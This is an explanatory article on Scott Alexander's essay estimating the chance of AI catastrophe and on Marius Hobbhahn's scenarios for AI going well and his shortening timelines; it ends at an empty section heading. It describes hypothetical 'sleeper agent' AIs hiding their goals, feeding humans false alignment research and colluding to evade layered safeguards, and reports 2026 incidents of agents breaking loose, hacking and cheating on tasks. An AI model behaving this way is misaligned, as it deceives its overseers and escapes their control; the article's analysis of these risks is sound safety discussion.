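# "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)" and Marius Hobbhahn's views on AI catastrophe

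## Scott Alexander's 2023 essay and the replies to it

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* is an essay by Scott Alexander on how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity, which he puts at 33%. He published it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 13 March 2023. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who has written on many of the same questions, did not write it, and no post of that title appears among his posts on the discussion sites LessWrong (June 2022 to February 2025) and EA Forum.

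Hobbhahn did doctoral work in machine learning at a Max Planck research school in Tübingen. He also worked part-time for Epoch, an organisation that studies progress towards transformative AI (AI powerful enough to profoundly change society and the economy). In May 2023 he announced the founding of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

A "doomer" is, informally, someone who thinks AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome, though definitions and time spans vary. Most of the worry is about superintelligence (AI that clearly outperforms humans at nearly all tasks) and alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend). Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take the doomer position in *The Problem*, arguing that if researchers build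 superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

### The estimates of March 2023

Alexander wrote for readers who already take the danger seriously, and he opened with a list showing how far apart even they are.

| Who | Estimate, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
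| Median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, philanthropic funder | 50%, on a related question |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist and prominent doomer | above 90% |

Yudkowsky was less isolated than he appears here. Alexander knew of other people whose estimates were above 50%, but could not think of many who were well known and had published a number. He wrote that his own estimate went up and down "more than I can really justify".

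The numbers do not all measure the same thing. A reader pointed out in the comments that Karnofsky's 50% was the chance that humans will stop being the main force in world events if AI able to automate science arrives this century. Another reader added that everyone might still live well in such a world. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a newer survey, from 2024, in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which puts the median at or above the top of the survey range in the 2023 list.

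### The hopeful case

Alexander starts by granting the premises of the scenario that pessimists usually describe. An AI could have one overriding goal, such as making paperclips, that would clash with human values because nobody knows how to express those values as a goal for a machine to maximise. The AI could also be intelligent enough to escape any confinement and invent a weapon that kills everyone at once. Alexander calls such a system a "world-killer".

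Alexander saw the AIs of March 2023 as collections of rules of thumb and learned responses, with no coherent goals. They usually answered questions well, and they were not clever enough to escape from anything. He expected many generations of AI between these and one that could kill everyone, and he thought people could get useful work out of them even if nobody had solved alignment. Some might only answer questions, as GPT did. Others might have goals that match human ones in situations resembling their training, so people could confine them to those situations. Others might have goals of their own but be weak enough for humans to coerce or bargain with.

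Alexander argues that AIs as capable as the great human geniuses, and perhaps far more capable, should exist before the first AI that could kill everyone. Such an AI would have to invent superweapons alone and in secret while humans tried to stop it, and Einstein and John von Neumann were not clever enough to do that. The outcome then depends on whether an AI that can kill everyone under hostile conditions arrives before or after AIs that can work out how to prevent it under ideal conditions. Alexander thinks it will arrive after them, because the helpful AIs would have all the computing power and data they could use, and human colleagues ready to run their experiments.

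Alexander describes four ways in which AIs not yet able to destroy the world might help prevent catastrophe. Millions of AIs as clever as Einstein, doing the equivalent of centuries of human work, might solve the alignment problem outright. If they don't, engineers might still learn from each generation's failures and build up fixes that carry over roughly to the next. Those failures might also frighten people into slowing AI development. Finally, friendly AIs only slightly less intelligent than one that could destroy the world might block its options in advance. In his example, AIs in 2050 warn that someone could turn a certain virus into a superpathogen, and millions of AIs develop vaccines that stop the first AI malevolent enough to use it.

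### The pessimistic case

Pessimists argue that a single defect could block all four routes to safety, so the margin of safety may be smaller than it looks. Alexander says he came to appreciate this argument by debating them.

New technologies start out full of faults, and engineers notice and repair most of them. A fault in an AI's motivation is different because the AI can hide it. Suppose developers train an AI to make cake, but the training process leaves it wanting some strange function of the positions of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this function 94%, while a bizarre crystal that no human wants satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows that people would switch it off or retrain it if it started making crystals, so it makes cake until they can no longer stop it.

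Alexander compares an AI that hides its goals, which he calls a "sleeper agent", to an American whose one purpose in life is to help the Soviet Union. A clever person in that position would pose as a patriot, spend years getting into the CIA, and wait for a chance to hand over secrets. Few humans manage this, because people are bad liars, make friends and want families. An AI might have none of these weaknesses. Researchers now usually call this behavior scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and tests have since found forms of it in real models.

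If the AIs helping with alignment are sleeper agents, they will offer a solution that is convincing, easy to use and wrong, and the next generation will inherit the same fault. Engineers who fix visible failures will find the faults that make an AI too stupid to hide and miss those that make it a good liar. People waiting for an alarming accident won't get one, because an obvious failure gains the AI nothing. A defence staffed by such AIs would be like an anti-Soviet military unit made up of Soviet spies. Sleeper agents wouldn't even need superweapons. They could wait while humans hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and then either strike together or leave humans with no role.

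### Six assumptions that divide the two cases

The pessimistic case is stronger the more coherent an AI is, meaning the more it resembles a single-minded pursuer of one goal. Training is a form of optimisation, and pessimists argue that optimising a capable system hard enough produces a "mesa-optimiser", a system that itself optimises for something. Intelligence and coherence also seem to rise together in nature: ants run on reflexes, while humans can make plans, such as joining a dating site to find a partner. But GPT had become far more useful than Alexander expected of something with so little coherence. He expects humanity to die if AIs become coherent at something like an IQ of 150, but to muddle through if that happens at 1,000. He leans towards hope because he expects the change to be gradual.

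**Whom AIs cooperate with.** The sugar-crystal AI could propose an alliance against humanity to a supposed steak-making robot that really wants protein crystals. It could also offer to side with humans against the robot, or tell them what is wrong with itself in exchange for a million dollars to spend on crystals. Alexander doubts that AIs with unrelated goals would naturally side with each other, just as communists and fascists don't unite to overthrow governments. A revolt would also take a great deal of discussion, which humans could notice. Yudkowsky worries that superintelligences could prove binding commitments to one another without communicating. Others point out that running an AI takes so much less computing power than training it that its developers could run hundreds of millions of copies, all in rapid contact. Alexander finds both ideas alarming, but expects AIs that are good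 at alignment research to come before AIs capable of such bargaining.

Events in 2026 have weakened the part of this argument that relies on humans noticing. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. Swarms of agents chose leaders and coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents came from one company and probably had much the same training, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AIs with different goals would combine. But it does show that AIs can discuss a lot with each other before people act on it.

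Alexander considers whether humans could check an AI's solution to alignment before relying on it. It took Newton to invent calculus, but anyone who uses it can confirm that it works, and an alignment solution might be just as easy to check. If the AI's solution is a string of meaningless characters to feed into the next AI, however, humans can only trust the AI that wrote it. A pessimistic friend of Alexander's replied that generations of students used Newton's theory of gravity, but only Einstein saw that it was subtly wrong. Alexander still leans towards hope because some approaches to alignment are easier to check than others. For example, researchers could try a proposed interpretability method, a way of reading what goes on inside a model, on many test AIs to see if it works.

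Alexander argues that an AI that killed everyone with nuclear weapons or a pandemic would soon lose its electricity. It would have to wait until robots ran all of industry, or else invent self-replicating nanomachines, "an industrial base in a can". He takes no side on whether such machines are possible, reporting that some scientists think they are physically impossible, while Yudkowsky thinks an AI at von Neumann's level might manage it by secretly training a second AI to do the design. If nanomachines are easy to invent, the weaker AIs that could help with alignment get very little time to do so. If they are impossible, there is probably no AI that could kill everyone, and the remaining danger looks more like a slave revolt.

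Readers argued about this assumption at length. One objected that bacteria have been evolving ways to survive attack for a billion years, and asked what weapon a nanomachine could have that nature has not already tried. A nanomachine that copies itself in the wild has to use the same common elements and chemical energy as a bacterium. On this view, humans beat tigers because they had fire, a forge and iron, which a microscopic machine cannot carry. The reply was that evolution's failure to produce something is weak evidence that it cannot exist. Large animals would have benefited from machine guns for millions of years but never evolved even a decent spear, and invasive microbes show that some niches are unfilled. Both sides have a point, but the energy argument counts much less against a designed organism that spreads like a disease than against a cloud of dust that kills everyone within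 hours.

Other readers questioned the assumption that an AI that killed humanity would need to outlive it. One suggested that an AI might be able to make a supervirus and still fail to grasp that it depends on humans. Another thought it could manage without them, given a few robots, some solar-powered servers and a planet full of spare parts. A third observed that AI is most competent when a human is in charge and supplies the goal, as with the program Alexander mentions that designed chemical weapons within hours. This last point is the most damaging, because the hopeful case assumes that capable humans all want humanity to survive.

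The psychologist Steven Pinker has since challenged the idea behind this assumption. He argues that intelligence is not a quantity of power, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop near the human level. But the superweapon scenario depends on a separate question, which is how much a very intelligent system could build without long series of experiments. Pinker returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which separates AI safety from AI doom.

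**Takeoff** is the transition from transformative AI to superintelligence, called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, worries that one training run may stumble on whatever separates humans from apes, so that AI jumps from an IQ of 90 to 1,000 with little or no time at 200. There would then be no AIs of intermediate ability to help with alignment research. Alexander leans towards hope because progress from one GPT model to the next had been gradual, though he concedes that some people think the whole disagreement depends on this point. Bensinger and colleagues warn that Go programs went, within about a year, from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the comparison may not carry over to alignment research, but it shows that gradual progress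 can still pass through the range of human ability quickly.

If people catch a few sleeper-agent AIs, they might conclude that any of their AIs could be deceiving them, or they might decide that one cake robot went wrong in one odd situation and the rest are fine. Alexander imagines a carmaker that refuses to recall a faulty model and whose cars help hide the fault from regulators. He is "not too optimistic" about how people would respond, though his optimism had grown a little after he saw how strongly they reacted to the fairly mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and how rapidly they switched from underreacting to overreacting to the coronavirus pandemic. He adds that people in a crisis may turn to whoever already has a plan.

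The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. The agents did not wait to misbehave, which counts against the prediction that misaligned AIs will behave perfectly until it is too late, but doesn't rule out that others are waiting. The human response looked more like the carmaker's. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI gave no account until the end of July. In August, the public learned that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

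### Alexander's later views

In 2023 Alexander asked readers to imagine AI at the level of human genius in the 2030s and world-killing AI in the 2040s. In mathematics, AI has reached the level of genius early. Alexander notes that OpenAI's models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. These results don't show genius across most fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers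 might arrive within a year if trends continue, but says they might not.

The hopeful case depends on the order of events, not their dates, so early arrival does not refute it. The pattern of progress is harder to reconcile with it, because AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, and much of alignment is not like that. Alexander likewise argues in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) that the philosophical side of alignment is very different from the objective, data-rich tasks that AI companies have most reason to train for. AI could therefore become skilled at automating the economy, or at destroying humanity, before it becomes skilled at alignment.

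Between the two statements, Alexander helped write "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI coding agents greatly speed up AI research during 2027, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says he was a part-time volunteer who did some of the writing and publicity and can take no credit for the forecast. He suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". His own median estimate for the explosion in AI capability was the later 2020s or early 2030s.

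*My AI Opinions* gives his estimates of when each level of AI will arrive. He puts the chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate of the gap between AGI and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is under four years, with a 25% chance of less than one. He also defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His median for the gap between AGI and that point is ten years, about as long as the interval he imagined in 2023. But he gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, and the helpers would have to do their work in that time.

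His estimate of the danger has fallen. He now gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, and says it would be 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives push them. A full P(doom), in the sense of death or permanent disempowerment, would be higher than 20%, because Alexander sees a further 30% chance that, if humanity escapes elimination, something else will permanently limit its potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a dictatorship or a nuclear war. Together, the two figures imply about a 44% chance of either outcome (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30).

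Alexander's underlying argument is the same as in 2023. He still thinks the dumbest AI that can solve alignment will probably arrive before the AIs that can bring about the point of no return. Hobbhahn also came to plan on using early AI systems for safety research. Alexander's new argument is that a misaligned AI would need good alignment research for itself, because it wants its successor to share its goals rather than random ones. It therefore can't just do the work badly, but has to do it well in secret and give humans a false version, which they have a better chance of catching than work that is merely bad.

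He is also more definite about warning shots, meaning AI accidents or misdeeds that fall short of catastrophe but are serious enough to prompt a change of course. To count, the event must frighten people about AI as much as the 11 September 2001 attacks frightened them about terrorism, or as much as COVID frightened them in March 2020. He gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, and a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause by then. This does not lower his 20% estimate much, partly because a pause is most likely in worlds that were already going well and partly because it may only postpone the danger.

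In the future Alexander considers most likely, AIs as good at alignment research as the top humans appear in the early 2030s, and some of them behave in ways that look like scheming. Researchers improve their probes for detecting deception while some AIs get better at evading them. The probes ultimately succeed, though Alexander admits this takes a good deal of luck. He suspects that he is more hopeful than most people in AI safety because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

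## Hobbhahn's 2022 scenarios in which AI goes well

On 28 June 2022, almost nine months before Alexander's essay appeared, Hobbhahn published *What success looks like* (2022) with Max Räuker, Yannick Mühlhäuser, Jasper Götting and Simon Grimm. The post describes how the arrival of powerful AI might turn out well. The five had noticed that people in AI safety had described many ways for AI to go wrong and few in which it went right, and Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" inspired them to attempt the opposite. They also quoted Holden Karnofsky, who saw "a big vacuum" where well-thought-through visions of success should be. Karnofsky thought AI companies might quickly endorse a good one, and that it could easily be worth billions of dollars to funders concerned with the long-term future.

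Hobbhahn and his co-authors wanted to know which actions would make a good outcome more likely, and did not argue that the risk is low. They attached no probabilities to their six scenarios, called several unlikely, and made others depend on demanding conditions, so someone with a very high P(doom) could accept nearly everything they wrote.

### Five of the six scenarios

In the most comfortable scenario, alignment proves much easier than expected. As models improve, they understand human values better and don't develop a strong tendency to seek influence. If one malfunctions, researchers can examine it with interpretability tools or get honest answers from it in other ways. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that powerful parties already treat weaker ones fairly well in many cases, often for simple reasons. Parents care for their children because evolution favoured those who did, elections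 keep governments roughly in line with citizens, and profit keeps companies roughly in line with their customers. Perhaps an equally simple mechanism would work for AI.

The authors would like this to be true but don't think it likely. They consider the analogies weak, and they note that markets can occasionally fail without great harm, while a single misaligned AI could be disastrous. Two of their examples also depend on a kind of power that people might not have over a superintelligence. Voters can remove a government from office, and customers can stop buying from a company. Of the examples, only parents' care for their children works without such power, and it took millions of years to evolve.

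Luck could also solve the problem. In this scenario, safety research produces no breakthrough, but the first transformative AI happens to understand its operators' intentions fairly accurately and mostly considers plans they would approve. Safety researchers persuade the operators to use it to develop ways of aligning later systems. Governments and companies help enforce these methods, and most developers adopt them willingly because the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, turns out to be very small. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this unlikely because it requires luck with the first system and then a successful strategy for keeping every unaligned one out of use. Alexander's hopeful case also has AIs doing alignment research, but it requires less luck because those AIs are too weak to kill everyone.

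In a third scenario, alignment is hard and people rely on many imperfect safeguards. Within ten years of the first transformative AI, several international companies have deployed powerful systems, and governments have given them strong incentives to put safety first. The companies test their models on large sets of alignment tasks, employ teams to look for failures, and build off switches into both software and hardware. Regulators use AI to monitor and forecast its effects on society. Occasionally a model passes several tests by deception, but a team investigating it discovers this. No model ever gets past all the safeguards, because people add and improve them faster than any AI learns to evade them.

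The authors find this more plausible than easy alignment, but they say it could fail if the safeguards don't keep up with increasingly intelligent AIs, if someone deliberately uses an AI for harm, or if several AIs cooperate to defeat the safeguards. Such cooperation looks less hypothetical after swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks in 2026.

The layers give more protection if they fail independently. Suppose five safeguards each miss 20% of deceptive models. If the misses are unrelated, all five will miss only about one deceptive model in 3,000 (0.2^5 = 0.00032). If the skill that defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, as many as one in five will get through. Alexander's pessimists expect something close to the second case, because a sleeper agent that understands its situation would try to behave well on every test.

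Two more scenarios depend on what states do. In one, the United States and China recognize a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. Lethal AI failures and alarming advances in autonomous weapons raise awareness during the 2020s, and computer scientists come to agree that the alignment problem is real. A few great powers then decide to prevent rushed or secret development of potentially transformative AI, even at significant cost. They restrict advanced systems, set up inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and support joint research until it produces robustly aligned AI. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this works only if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can keep one another in check. They expect countries to keep developing such AI in their own interest unless cheating can be reliably prevented, which would probably be expensive.

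The last scenario is an "Apollo Project for AI". Transformative AI turns out to need more computing power than private companies can afford, so states take over the largest programmes. One government project gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on alignment without fearing that a rival will overtake it. It offers other countries access to its technology if they stop their own programmes, and it compromises with them on political goals. Countries that refuse face severe economic pressure. The project might be able to do this before it has built transformative AI, as long as everyone agrees that it is clearly ahead.

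Hobbhahn and his co-authors think it somewhat unlikely that anyone would get so far ahead, because many countries want to lead and it is hard to judge who is leading. They add that a country with a safe lead might not use it well. The premise about cost has not yet come true, because private companies still build the leading models in 2026.

### An accident that leads to regulation

Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a future in which people act only after a disaster. By 2040, AI runs supply chains, drives cars and does a growing range of other work. The public cares little about AI safety. Alignment remains difficult, and many companies spend money on a problem only if it makes their products less useful.

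Then an advanced AI at a leading quantitative finance firm finds a loophole and exploits it without human direction. Its trades quickly cause the worst stock market crash in history while earning it extraordinary wealth. The recession that follows destroys hundreds of millions of jobs and leads to humanitarian crises in developing countries. People are furious that the rules were so loose, and AI safety advocates use the opportunity to persuade governments to pass much stricter ones.

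Under the new rules, companies may use AIs above a certain level of capability only within a global framework. Each system has to pass a long list of tests, and alignment researchers may have to vet it individually. Governments ban advanced AI for some purposes, including weapons and financial trading. These restrictions slow AI severely, which gives alignment researchers more time. The accident also brings them money and new colleagues, and they develop much better solutions.

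The crash is a huge warning shot, and the scenario depends on the same kind of public alarm that Alexander hoped for. The crash has to be bad enough to overcome commercial resistance, but not so bad that civilisation can't recover. People have to be able to trace it to the AI. Advocates need proposals ready while the outrage lasts, and researchers have to use the extra time to find solutions. The trading AI doesn't try to stay hidden until it can't be stopped, so an accident like this might alert people to the dangers of AI in general without revealing the sleeper agents that worry pessimists most.

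Hobbhahn and his co-authors modelled the scenario on nuclear power, which governments now regulate heavily and which countries might use more if several accidents had not happened. Nuclear power shows that accidents can hold back a valuable technology for decades. But a country that restricted AI would give up far more, because AI has many uses, while nuclear power has one main use and other energy sources can replace it.

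Hobbhahn and colleagues are aware of this problem. They judge the scenario somewhat unlikely because they find it implausible that governments will jointly and effectively regulate something so useful and varied, but they consider it more likely than the scenarios with easy alignment or layers of safeguards. A disaster might give governments the political will they otherwise lack. But the scenario's happy ending still depends on effective global regulation, so the same doubt applies to it. Hobbhahn returned to the subject of accidents in 2025. The real incidents of 2026 did far less damage than the imaginary crash.

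Elsewhere in the post, the authors cite aviation as another industry that learned from disasters. Publicity about plane crashes made airlines afraid of losing revenue, and the industry responded with checklists, backup systems and designs that allow for human error. Accidents improved the way people build and operate planes without bringing aviation to a halt. The authors offer this as a model for the attitude AI developers should have. It would require less of governments than the nuclear example does.

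### Catalysts for success

The practical part of the post lists "catalysts", or things that could plausibly make a good outcome more likely. The post matches the most important ones to each scenario.

| Scenario | Main catalysts |
|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Fast technical progress |
| Many safeguards work together | Benchmarks, fire alarms, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, safety norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
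| An accident leads to regulation | Lobbying, publicity, growth of the research field, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
| The first system happens to be aligned | Treaties, domestic laws, steering development towards kinds of AI that are easier to align |
| The US and China cooperate | Treaties, monitoring and control of computing power, diplomacy |
| One state project gains a safe lead | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

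A red team deliberately looks for failures, for example by testing an AI in extreme situations or using interpretability tools to find out what it really believes. It can belong to the developer or to an outside organisation. Auditing firms would check whether companies and governments follow agreed safety standards. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that these auditors may have conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. They suggest that private firms might keep up better with such a fast-changing field, but don't claim that private auditors are clearly better than public ones. Hobbhahn put this part of the list into practice when he founded Apollo Research less than a year later.

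The authors use "fire alarm" to mean a warning that goes off when an AI crosses a threshold that people set beforehand, such as suddenly buying a lot of resources at once. An alarm like that might have caught the trading AI early, although the authors list fire alarms only under the scenario with many safeguards. Contingency plans would specify in advance who must be informed, which teams must act and how urgent each kind of emergency is. The authors borrow this idea from military war plans and argue that it may be too late to work these things out once an AI emergency has begun.

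Monitoring computing power matters most for an agreement between rival states, because each needs a way to know whether the other is cheating. The authors expected that training transformative AI would take a large concentration of chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large computing facilities use so much energy that they are hard to hide, "at least for now". An international organisation could therefore track the hardware. This catalyst weakens if developers learn to train dangerous systems with much less computing power.

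When a reader asked whether the catalysts were listed in order of importance, Hobbhahn said the order was random, so the list is of limited help in deciding what to do first. The authors explain that the choice would depend on factors including how soon transformative AI arrives, how many organisations are building it and how large the alignment tax is. Five developers can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred. A fast takeoff, which for them might mean a year or less, would leave little time to pass laws after an accident.

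### Objections from readers

The sharpest objection on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, was to the accident scenario. One commenter thought the public and governments would pay much more attention to AI even without a major accident, because its abilities would become greater and more obvious. The alarm over the Bing chatbot came within nine months, so this prediction has held up better than the scenario, in which the public still cares little in 2040.

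The commenter also doubted that an accident would lead to sensible policy. If one state caused a global catastrophe, others might be angry at that state and fix the specific weakness that allowed it, without deciding that everyone should slow down. Even strong rules would probably cover AI's deployment but not its development, which would do little against the danger Yudkowsky describes, in which an AI may be lethal before anyone sells it. The rules might also cover only the field where the accident happened, since an accident in another field gives governments no obvious reason to stop companies from building larger language models.

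Hobbhahn did not reply to this comment, which identifies a real gap in the scenario. Regulation in the scenario is supposed to slow both development and deployment, but nearly all the measures described restrict how companies may use an AI. For example, a ban on AI trading would be a natural response to a crash caused by AI trading, but a company could still train a much more powerful model for something else. Nuclear power is also a poor guide, because a reactor is dangerous mainly once someone runs it, while an AI could escape or deceive its developers during testing.

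Another reader objected that the easy-alignment scenario doesn't address whose goals the AI serves. Bad actors might build the first aligned system, or well-meaning developers might build it and have no idea what to do next. The reader was nervous about relying on the AI to advise them. Hobbhahn agreed that the criticism was fair but said that addressing every problem would have made the post much longer. The omission matters most for the scenarios in which one project or one lucky developer comes out ahead, because an aligned AI would then give its owners enormous power.

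An anonymous commenter asked whether success would last. Extinction is permanent, but building one aligned AI doesn't prevent someone else from building a misaligned one. An AI strong enough to prevent that would have a worrying amount of power over the world. People might also believe that an AI was aligned when its goals differed slightly from theirs, and find out only later.

Hobbhahn called how AI could go well a very important question that probably deserved its own post. He was very uncertain, but thought the most realistic good outcome was a mixture of many approaches that never felt fully stable. He compared it to the situation with nuclear weapons today "but on steroids", where several actors control the technology, most follow some rules, and some organisations try to stop it from spreading, yet a small disturbance could still destroy everything. He could see no realistic scenario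 more stable than the current nuclear one, and did not find that very reassuring.

A user called Sharmake thought that AI would be even less stable than nuclear weapons, but that keeping it aligned for 50 to 100 years would be enough, since people could deal with the time after that later. Hobbhahn granted that people might avoid catastrophe in an unstable world, but he still wanted to reduce the risk as much as possible beforehand.

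In his view, real stability would probably require either enough trust for rivals to build advanced AI together or control strict enough to stop all but one of them from building it. The second possibility is close to a scenario the authors deliberately left out, a "pivotal act", in which one actor takes a single decisive step to make the world safe, perhaps before human-level AI exists. When a reader suggested one, Hobbhahn replied that the authors had considered including it but feared it would give the effective altruism community a bad reputation. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, accepted that they might not want to discuss the frightening versions. But he thought it tragic that people so rarely discussed the other kinds, and urged the authors not to assume that every pivotal act must be frightening.

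## How Hobbhahn's timelines shortened, and the plan that followed

The stock market crash in the 2022 scenario happens around 2040, which leaves people almost two decades to prepare. By January 2025, Hobbhahn expected that an AI able to replace a top AI researcher would exist in 2027. His timelines shortened in several steps, most of which he explained.

### From 2036 to 2030 or earlier

Hobbhahn started from "bio anchors", a forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 and that many people in AI safety relied on. It estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. It then projects when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets will make that training affordable.

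Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, used Cotra's method with different inputs. Cotra's central assumption was that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third as much. He argued that humans learn inefficiently, from little data and without being able to learn in parallel, so our brains may have to be bigger than a machine's would.

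He also thought algorithms were improving about twice as fast as Cotra had assumed, halving the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. Her estimate left out the software that gets more out of AI chips and AI's own contribution to AI research. Finally, he gave much less weight to two of the biological comparisons. One uses all the computation of evolution, which he considered far less efficient than modern training methods. The other uses the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the model.

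The table shows the years by which each version gives a 10%, 50% or 75% chance that someone could train transformative AI.

| Version | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess, 2020 | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Hobbhahn's personal view, November 2022 | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |
| Hobbhahn's best guess using the model | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive version | before 2025 | 2032 | 2038 |

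Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for someone to build such a model and for it to transform the economy. His personal estimate was later than the one from his version of Cotra's model because he wanted to leave room for wars, pandemics and things nobody had thought of. He stressed that he had not gone looking for reasons to shorten the timeline. One of his changes lengthened it, because he thought hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra expected.

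Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds that most of the model's disputed assumptions have held up, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Hobbhahn was therefore right that the model's date was too late.

In December 2022 he turned the 2036 estimate into a story, *The next decades might be wild*. In it, AI makes major discoveries in several sciences and writes more than 90% of all code before 2030, while robots still struggle outside simulations. Governments are so busy with scams, hacking and liability disputes that they rarely discuss long-term risks. In the 2030s, AI systems choose their own research projects and robots replace plumbers and mechanics.

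By early April 2023 Hobbhahn thought this was too slow. He added a note saying he expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. In his median world, an AI would effectively be running a company like Google, even if a human was still legally in charge.

In December 2023, Hobbhahn reviewed his bio anchors post and judged even its aggressive version too conservative. His median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier. He noted that he was confused about when transformative AI would arrive because he had conflicting beliefs about the economic effects of powerful AI. He withdrew his argument about slow hardware progress, which had ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers normally use. He also gave "substantial" probability to an AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026.

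Hobbhahn's timelines shortened partly because of conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of "AI 2027". Hobbhahn wrote that Kokotajlo had consistently better intuitions about timelines than anyone else he knew of, and that Kokotajlo's arguments had shifted his views several times. Their forecasts are therefore not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached his dates alone.

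### The forecast of January 2025

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2 January 2025), Hobbhahn imagined an AI company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He wanted to have the best possible plan to offer, but he considered the existing proposals insufficient for such high stakes. He thought AI was becoming too capable for companies to proceed responsibly without a clear plan, and he asked them to publish theirs so that outsiders could criticise and improve them.

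These were his median dates:

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI does machine learning engineering tasks of about 30 minutes fairly reliably, and tasks of two to four hours with strong elicitation |
| 2025 | AI does tasks of two to four hours reliably, and sometimes medium-quality research with strong elicitation |
| 2026 | AI does eight-hour tasks reliably, and sometimes research worthy of a top conference with strong elicitation |
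| 2027 | An AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss |
| 2028 | AI companies have 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers, and AI can do roughly every knowledge job |
| 2029 | Robotics is much better, and AI can do over 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
| 2030 | Billions of superhuman AIs work in every part of society, including politics and the military |

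The task lengths are how long a human would need to do the tasks. "Elicitation" means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts and tools. Hobbhahn thought an AI able to replace a top researcher might even arrive by the end of 2025 or in 2026. But he asked sceptical readers only to accept that his scenario had more than a 10% chance, which he considered enough to require a plan.

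Hobbhahn had three main reasons for the dates. First, progress since GPT-2 had been faster than most people anticipated, and he saw no strong evidence that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. Second, the AI companies expected similar dates. They have an incentive to exaggerate, but several people who had left them, including Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, still argued for short timelines. Third, he saw no fundamental obstacle left. He had once thought there was about a 30% chance that models couldn't make good use of extra computing power while working on an answer, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models convinced him otherwise.

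The researcher Tamay Besiroglu had argued that a shortage of hardware might slow AI self-improvement, because automated researchers could come up with ideas quickly and still have to wait for chips to test them. Hobbhahn accepted that this was possible, but thought AI could plausibly keep improving itself through better software alone. His forecast depends heavily on this from 2028 onwards, when huge numbers of automated researchers are supposed to speed up progress.

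### Two minimum conditions

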